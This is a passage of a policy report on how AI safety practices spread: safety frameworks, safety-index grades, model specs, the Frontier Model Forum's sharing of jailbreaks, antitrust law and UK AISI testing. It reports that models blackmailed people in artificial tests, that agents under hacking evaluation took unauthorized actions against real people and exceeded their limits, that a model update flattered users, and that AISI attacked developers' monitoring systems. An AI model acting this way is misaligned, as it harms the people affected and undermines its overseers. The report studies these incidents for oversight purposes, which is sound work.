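| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
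| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | None |
| Plan for updating the policy | 12 | 12 | None |

The total rose from 84 out of a possible 108 in METR's March edition to 89 in December, but some of this increase probably doesn't reflect changes in the policies. METR's list of policies shows updates after the March edition only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but three of the gains were for Cohere and NVIDIA. This suggests that METR reclassified text that had not changed. The count for the timing of tests stayed at nine because METR added Meta and dropped xAI.

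The elements that appear in all twelve frameworks are easy to promise in general terms. The least common elements are full elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do) and conditions for halting development. A company that halts development could lose its place in the market. Four frameworks contain no conditions for halting, even though all twelve companies had accepted in Seoul that they might have to stop.

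Companies that METR counts as having capability thresholds can also define them very differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on whether AI would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario. If a developer builds a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a rival already sells an equally helpful one, the new model crosses OpenAI's threshold because novices had no such help in 2021. It arguably does not cross Meta's, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. METR also counts xAI, although xAI's framework describes its thresholds only as ones it "may utilize".

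Companies promise different responses if a model reaches a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some companies commit to measures as strong as deleting a model's weights, while others commit only to pausing development. Companies also differ in how large a safety margin they leave between test results and the threshold.

"Accountability" covers an even looser range of commitments. G42 promises annual external audits of its compliance. Under its framework as of May 2025, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks in their study a score of zero for internal audit.

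### How much good practice goes uncopied

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational benchmark. They describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025.

The "peer ceiling" is a more useful figure for studying imitation. It combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, as if one company had copied every leading provision. Such a framework would score 54%, three times the median. All the text is public, so secrecy cannot explain why companies have not copied it.

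The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, where the peer ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, the ceiling is only 39% and the median is 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance methods exist but companies have not adopted them, while good methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, companies could improve their governance a lot by copying each other, but their risk analysis much less.

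On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that lead in model capabilities, so the leaders might be able to learn from smaller companies. But a promise is also easier to make for a company whose models are unlikely to trigger it soon.

Imitation can also lower standards. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors' models or allow a company to weaken safeguards that competitors lack, so when one company lowers its standards, others can use that to justify lowering theirs.

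### The AI Safety Index and its critics

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers practices and outcomes as well as documents. Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, from public sources and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in whichever of six domains they knew well. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

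| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Even the leaders had large gaps. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Thresholds were rarely quantitative, so outsiders could not tell what result would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI was the only company to say how its external testing related to internal use, and it finished that testing after a period of broad internal use.

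There are good reasons not to read much into the grades. The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and that it is hard to tell a careless company from a secretive one. It set no fixed weights for indicators within a domain, so two experts could grade the same evidence differently. Small differences in score mean little, and the report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

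Companies also get credit on some indicators for cooperating or agreeing with the institute, including one for answering its survey and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still manage its own risks well.

Rankings also depend on what the scorer measures. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework above Google DeepMind's, 21% to 20%, because Meta described threats and monitoring in more detail. AI Lab Watch, which assessed a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

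It is unclear how much the index changes companies' behavior. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing more detail on threats, but it was also facing legal deadlines. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the original edition, did not return the survey.

### Model specifications

A second type of document, the model specification, has begun to spread in a similar way. It describes how a developer intends its model to behave, such as which requests it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. According to the Future of Life Institute, only two of the nine companies had published one by June 2026. These were OpenAI, which calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which calls its own a constitution.

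That November, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues reported in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that frontier developers "from around the world" had begun to publish specifications. The researchers found little independent guidance on writing one, so they wrote some. Developers also face official pressure, because the EU's code of practice commits its signatories to describe each model's intended behavior in the report they prepare on it (GovAI, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*).

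Outsiders can check compliance with a specification more easily than compliance with a framework. Anyone with access to a model can compare its answers with the specification, but usually only insiders can see whether a company followed its framework before a release. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers, using prompts written by an AI model, 20 for each statement in documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the main result, each of the three companies' models graded its own answers for compliance with its developer's document. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

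Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, and the models are now old, so these figures don't measure how often models misbehave in everyday use. Google's low score is also partly unfair, because the document was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. The AI judges could also be too literal. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's specification required a disclaimer and only generic advice.

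Anthropic's models also complied better overall with OpenAI's specification than OpenAI's own models did, although OpenAI's did better on some statements, such as the one on keeping refusals short. This suggests that a good score may depend more on a model's general training than on whether its developer published a particular document. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should explain how they get models to follow their specifications and report how well they succeed.

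Even so, critics can hold a company to its specification. When an OpenAI update in April 2025 made a model more likely to flatter its users, people could point out that this broke OpenAI's own published rules.

### Changed conduct or more paperwork

The index contains some evidence that companies with frameworks also do more testing. Its risk assessment grades cover tests that companies carried out, not promises. All four companies without a framework got an F, and the five with one got between a D− and a C+. But a company that takes severe risks seriously is likely both to test its models and to write a framework, and one that publishes little would score badly on both. A framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite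 having committed to share its test results.

Frameworks have probably had their clearest effect on how companies make decisions. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% on setting out how the company decides whether to develop or deploy a model, which gives staff a procedure to invoke when they are worried. There is much less evidence that imitation spreads the most demanding parts, such as independent checks or a firm commitment to stop. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may work better as internal risk management tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

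CSIS found that the US state AI laws that passed were mostly modest and mirrored industry practice, so a provision that enough companies copy may become a legal duty, even if it began as paperwork. But California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to copy their competitors' vaguest wording.

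## The Frontier Model Forum and information sharing between competitors

Developers can copy what their rivals publish, but some useful safety knowledge is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to make public. For example, criminals could use a working trick for getting past a model's safeguards, even though other developers need to know about it to repair their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, gives six American companies a private way to exchange such information. It also publishes guidance based on its members' methods.

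### Members, money and control

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole, according to the forum's *Our mission*. The companies whose practices the forum hopes to improve therefore control its budget. US tax law puts it in the same category as trade associations, although it says it does not lobby.

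The forum's job is to identify best practices and support standards, advance safety research, and help people share information. Its *Updates* page lists five workstreams, which cover biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks.

The forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which has made grants to researchers since April 2024. Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That is very little for companies the size of the forum's members. But grants like these can pay for research that no single developer has much reason to fund, because all its rivals would benefit too.

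In 2024, the forum's *Membership* page listed the criteria for joining. A company had to be able to build or deploy frontier models. It also had to publish guidelines for managing their risks, support outside safety research, help fund the forum for at least three years, and have a safety review process that could lead it to delay or suspend a release.

The forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company somewhat behind the leaders can qualify for membership. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* noted in summer 2026 that the members did not include any startups or SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

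### From members' methods to published advice

Testing models for dangerous abilities shows how a practice moves through the forum. Safety specialists from the member companies described their methods in interviews and workshops. The forum then published *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in July 2024. Some of its advice is quite practical:

- Testers should put the same request in several ways, because a model that refuses to explain how to make an explosive device may answer a question about homemade fireworks.
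- They should test the whole product, including its safeguards, as well as the model underneath.
- They can publish some test questions and keep others secret. Outside experts can then judge the method, but future models cannot pick up all the answers in training.

The forum built on this brief, according to its list of *Publications*. It classified types of tests in December 2024, proposed tiers for reporting the results of biological tests in March 2025, and published a technical report on capability assessments that April. It also commented on two NIST drafts, one about misuse and the other about testing.

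There is little evidence that any company or government changed its practices because of the forum's work. Influence is hard to detect because the forum mostly documents what its members already do. The 2024 brief, for instance, advised testers to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Meta later set its thresholds in similar terms, but the company was already a member when the forum wrote the brief and may have contributed the idea.

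It is also unclear whether governments have adopted the forum's advice. NIST's website hosts a Frontier Model Forum summary of a later brief, but this does not show that NIST follows its advice. Formal standards may be a better way to reach companies outside the forum. Meserole told Congress that the forum contributes to standards work and pointed to INCITS 594, a US project to standardize how developers manage frontier risks.

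Comparing methods also doesn't settle disagreements about them. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* compared how the six members set their thresholds. The forum left open whether to measure risk against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI's biological threshold does, or against one that moves as rivals release new models. A fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer when its rivals press ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline can lead to what the forum calls "risk creep". If each new model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by one percentage point over the best rival model, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases raise the chance by ten points.

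### The 2025 information-sharing agreement

The forum first shared information by alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on threats. Meanwhile, members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out a broader agreement. All the members had signed it by March 2025, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

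The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has tampered with.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

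Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that makes its model give advice on biological weapons, and suspects that it also works on other developers' models. Anthropic can share the details in confidence with the forum's other members, who can then try the jailbreak on their own models and train them to resist it. The agreement limits members to nine safety and security uses of the information, listed in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026), so they may not use it to make their products more competitive in other ways. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect trade secrets and keep the exchanges within competition law. Sharing is voluntary, so Anthropic could also keep the discovery to itself.

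In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the system to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These are the most specific results the forum has reported.

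The update does not give the number of exchanges, the companies that contributed or what any of them fixed. In May the forum again credited sharing with making members' systems safer, without giving an example. The forum could publish the number of warnings each year and how long recipients took to act on them without giving attackers much help, though it has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. Until it publishes those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether members share most of what they find or only what is convenient.

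The forum's limited membership is a larger gap, since attackers can turn to any capable model whose developer did not receive the warning. The forum planned to pilot information sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

The forum also wants to keep this kind of sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting. It argues that near misses usually belong in voluntary channels, and that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for the companies. Members can receive information through a voluntary channel without contributing their own, so regulators that rely on one may never learn how common near misses are.

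### How cybersecurity companies share

Cybersecurity has similar bodies, called information sharing and analysis centers, which usually serve a single industry, such as banking or health care. Members warn each other about attacks, for instance by sharing the addresses of computers that attackers use. Meserole sees the forum's channel as a complement to these centers and would rather strengthen existing channels than build new ones.

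Some of what the centers share is easier to use than a report of a jailbreak, because every bank can block the same malicious address. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may fail on another's, so each recipient has to test it.

The centers also have firmer legal protection. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about competition law. The agencies announced that the law should not prevent legitimate sharing. According to Just Security, some uncertainty remained, and 20 months later Congress passed an act that explicitly protected companies.

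That act does not cover the newer risks from AI models, and its future is uncertain. ArcaMax reported that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two of the forum's members, OpenAI and Anthropic, cooperated more directly. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results that August. They gave each other access through their developer APIs and relaxed some of the usual external safeguards so that the tests would show more of how the models themselves behaved.

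OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions designed to provoke errors, so they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models, which answered more of the questions.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly for signs that they would act against people's interests. It found o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, including weapons. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail people in artificial scenarios that gave them a strong motive.

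The exercise showed that competitors could examine each other's models and publish unflattering results about their own. Each company also had its models tested by people who did not share all of its assumptions. But the scores don't reliably show which company's models were safer, because each developer had built its tests with its own models in mind. The models had also already been released, so no release decision depended on the results.

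It is unclear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. That suggests the companies were still cooperating, but does not show that they ran a second round of tests.

### What competition law allows

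Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts agreements between rivals because they can leave customers with higher prices, fewer products or slower progress. US courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing any harm to competition against any benefit to it.

If two developers compare their methods for testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, customers lose nothing, because both developers can improve their tests and still release their models whenever they like. If the developers agree that neither will release its next model before June, customers lose months of competition between the two products, and a court might see an agreement to restrict output, which can be illegal whatever its effects. Sharing test methods can also become risky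 if a company passes on its launch dates or prices at the same time.

An agreement between AI developers to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down on the grounds that competition makes them careless.

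Lawyers' caution can also inhibit exchanges that are probably legal, such as sharing information about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. American developers accuse Chinese companies of using distillation on a large scale to copy their models' abilities without the safeguards. Each developer sees only some of the suspicious accounts and patterns of use, so they would learn more by pooling their information. But Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to spot distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

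The federal agencies made the uncertainty worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Still, competition law may not explain all the reluctance to share. The Just Security article acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries play a part, and a company that does not want to share can use legal risk as an excuse. The article's writers developed an earlier proposal for legislation and gave input on the current bill.

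Coordination between competitors does carry legal risk, however. A lawsuit in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The accusation does not prove that any such agreement existed.

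### Three ways to reduce the legal risk

| Remedy | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a specific plan | The Justice Department or FTC tells companies how it views what they propose | Often takes months |
| General guidance | The agencies explain which kinds of cooperation they consider acceptable | Does not stop private or state lawsuits |
| Exemption by law | Companies that meet set conditions get a defense in court | Could shelter collusion and is hard to revise |

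Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bipartisan exemption in July 2026 (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information or assistance about listed risks, including theft by certain foreign countries, weapons, and loss of control over AI. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, but only after giving the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

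In either case, a company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that reducing these risks was essentially its only purpose. The Justice Department could ask a court to block an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

These safeguards are substantial, but they have weaknesses when applied to delays. Companies would have to notify the department but would not have to wait for its approval. The notices would be exempt from public-records requests, so customers and smaller rivals might not know that an agreement existed. The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it does not list these exclusions for delays. Companies would have to rely on the stricter test of purpose, and courts would have to judge the motives of businesses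 that might profit from a delay.

That possibility makes many people suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called a bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

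Competition specialists tend to prefer something more modest than a formal antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought regulation in advance would be better than either option. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

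The case for clearer antitrust protection is much stronger for sharing safety information than for joint delays. Guidance on sharing test methods, jailbreaks and attack patterns would remove an obstacle to useful work with little harm to competition, and a narrow law could deal with private lawsuits. A joint delay might prevent far more harm, but it would also give the largest developers power over the pace of the whole market. If a delay is necessary, a government could require it of every developer, including those that would never join a voluntary agreement.

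### Candor without penalties

The most common criticism of the forum is that it cannot force its members to adopt a practice or punish them for dropping one. Since joining, four of the six members (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) have weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause at danger thresholds. Membership did not prevent this because the forum's criteria only required a review process that might delay a release, and a company can keep such a process while giving itself much more freedom to go ahead.

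The usual defense of the forum's lack of penalties is that it makes candor possible. An engineer who finds a serious flaw will be slower to tell competitors about it if the forum can fine the company or publicize the failure. The forum argues that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will share less if they fear legal trouble or losing ground to rivals.

This reply is persuasive for jailbreaks and threats, where other developers need a quick warning and blame can be assigned later, but less so for the forum's work on best practices. Checking whether a member runs the tests the forum recommends would not require anyone to admit a new flaw. Candor and pressure can coexist, as they do among nuclear operators, who let their peers inspect them in confidence and still face consequences for poor results.

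Another option is to keep the forum as a place for confidential exchange and give enforcement to another organization. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

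## Government testing institutes and technical standards bodies

Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide what to tell each other. A government institute that tests their models can find out some of this information directly, and it does not depend on their fees. The UK set up one such institute, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Technical standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), work much more slowly but write for companies worldwide. Neither AISI nor ISO can force a developer to adopt a safety practice, so they have to persuade developers or make the practice easier to adopt.

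### What a tester learns from several companies

AISI has voluntary partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it tests some models before release. Developers let it switch off filters that block misuse, so it can see abilities that ordinary customers, including rival companies, cannot. It has also attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, which few developers would let a competitor do, and it published early lessons from that work in July 2026.

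AISI can then tell a company what it found. In AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, the institute gave the example of a developer strengthening its safeguards after hearing about a specific attack. It also described three levels of testing that it was piloting:

- **Light:** automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
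- **Standard:** one to two weeks of testing that includes manual work, such as inventing new attacks.
- **Elevated:** several weeks of work by experts, sometimes including trials of whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools.

A worrying result at one level triggers the next, so the institute can save its specialists for the models that need them most.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. This suggests the feedback is useful, but it doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities developers fixed, or whether other companies adopted the same fixes. AISI said in 2024 that the science was too new for its tests to certify a model as safe.

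### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

AISI also released Inspect, its toolkit for evaluating AI models, as open-source software in spring 2024. Testers use Inspect to give a model a task and any tools it needs, then score the result. The software logs each step and can run the same test on models from different developers. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

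Free software lowers the cost of testing, but it does not provide the experts or computing power that serious tests require.

AISI reported that by June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code, though this doesn't show how many organizations use it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, replaced its own system with Inspect after a three-month trial, because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments' institutes use it too. AISI's examples are outside testers, not frontier developers. There is good evidence that Inspect has spread among evaluators, but little evidence that it has changed how developers test their own models.

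Software alone is not enough to run dangerous tests safely, so that month AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems around Inspect. It has five parts:

- **Evaluate:** write tests that others can repeat and compare.
- **Isolate:** contain each test according to its risk.
- **Connect:** control and record researchers' access to companies' models.
- **Run:** give researchers the machines and data they need.
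- **Scale:** host the largest open-weight models.

An organization can copy the whole system or only the parts it lacks. Less than six weeks after publishing the playbook, AISI found that its own controls had been too loose.

### How AISI responded to its own failure

The failure occurred when AI agents that AISI was testing for hacking ability acted against real people. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found unauthorized actions in 10. It contacted those affected and disclosed the incident in August, while its riskiest tests were on hold.

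AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is useful to other testers because it explains the institute's own mistakes:

- It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- Its general security monitoring caught the problem afterwards. Nothing was watching the test as it ran.
- Some instructions contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its intended limits.
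- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse their internet access, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It promised to add monitoring that could block an agent's actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also began auditing past tests for similar behavior. It finished the first phase of this work with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most testing around the start of October, when it published the changes. Later that month, it published a further investigation into why the main model involved behaved as it did.

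Other testers probably had some of the same weaknesses, since AISI says its choices about internet access and filters were common practice. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) gave similar advice. It told testers to limit agents' permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and not rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's disclosure may not have prompted this advice, since several organizations had similar incidents in 2026.

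AISI's openness is a good model for developers, but they would find it harder to copy because the institute has no customers to lose and its two-month pause did not let a competitor overtake it. AISI also chose for itself which lessons to draw. It planned an independent review by METR, but in August the two organizations were still deciding what it would cover.

### The US center in the Commerce Department

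The American counterpart to AISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In October 2026 AISI referred to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is apparently CAISI's new name. This would fit President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", described by Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

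CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had updated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI has much less money than AISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put British government backing for AISI at £360 million, or about $480 million, and CAISI's funding for the year at about $10 million. The British figure appears to cover more than one year, so the annual gap is probably smaller.

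In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave the most important judgments about models' hacking ability to a different agency, the National Security Agency. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the agency's director sets a classified standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developers release them to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The federation objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes, and wants federally funded research centers to provide an independent check.

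In August the US administration finished designing its voluntary hacking tests for AI models, but an official did not immediately say what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A process this secret cannot do much to spread good practice, but the government could publish its methods and keep only the most sensitive questions secret.

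CAISI's freedom to publish also became uncertain in June, when Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that CAISI might no longer share its findings with the public. In July, however, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. For now, American developers can probably learn more from the government's public guidance, such as its October practices for containing AI agents, than from its tests.

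### The international network's best-practice document

Government institutes also compare methods through an international network founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they replaced the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes with one that emphasizes measurement. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

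The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026. The document covers automated tests, in which software, rather than a person, grades each answer. It advises testers to decide first why they are running a test and exactly which ability they want to measure, and then to look for an existing test of suitable difficulty whose questions the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

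The number of questions also affects how precise a score is. If a model scores 60% on a test with 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so testers could not confidently say it was better than a model that scored 55%.

The network also says testers should always grade models' answers in the same way, but may need to prompt each model differently to find the most it can do. They should record every change they make. Settings such as the number of attempts can greatly affect results. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Two testers could report very different abilities for the same model if they didn't say how many attempts they had allowed.

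Testers should check a sample of the automated grades against human judgments. The network warns that automation can lead people to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

This is sound advice, but it leaves out many of the tests that matter most for severe risks, including tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, measurements of how often a model misbehaves, and trials of how much a model helps people cause harm. The document is written for outside evaluators, so it would reach frontier developers mostly through the people who test their models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says future guidance will focus particularly on agents. The members already have some shared experience in this area. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise on testing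 agents that the UK, Singapore and Japan led in 2025.

The network moves guidance quickly from one government to another. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) reported that the consensus there reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft guide to automated tests. The network based its own guide on that draft. The Australian government published it online as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) on July 24, one day after AISI announced it. It is too early to tell how many evaluators follow it.

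### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI's influence depends on seeing new models, but it has no legal power to demand them. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished reviewing them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both set to withhold models, and it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The administration then withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI regained access after 17 days.

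Even a gap that short matters because AISI's standard tests take one to two weeks, so a developer could release a model during the gap before the institute had tested it. The episode also showed that AISI can lose access if a foreign government interferes, even when its relations with companies are good.

An institute that needs companies' cooperation has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. AISI has still published unflattering results about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has softened or left out other findings.

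Parliament could give AISI a right to test models before their release in the UK. AISI would then no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but an American company might release its models later in Britain or not at all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI also do more work that does not require early access. For example, it could help set requirements for private testing firms, and the UK's accreditation service could certify those that met them.

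### Who writes formal standards

A formal standard is a document of common rules or guidelines that experts agree on and a recognized body approves. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many international standards. Their members are national standards organizations, which send experts from companies, governments and universities to negotiate the text. Companies usually follow standards voluntarily, but customers can require them in contracts and lawmakers can refer to them in legislation.

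An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, roughly the time in which Anthropic has produced nine versions of its safety framework. ISO then reviews the standard every five years, while IEC reviews its standards at intervals of three to 12 years.

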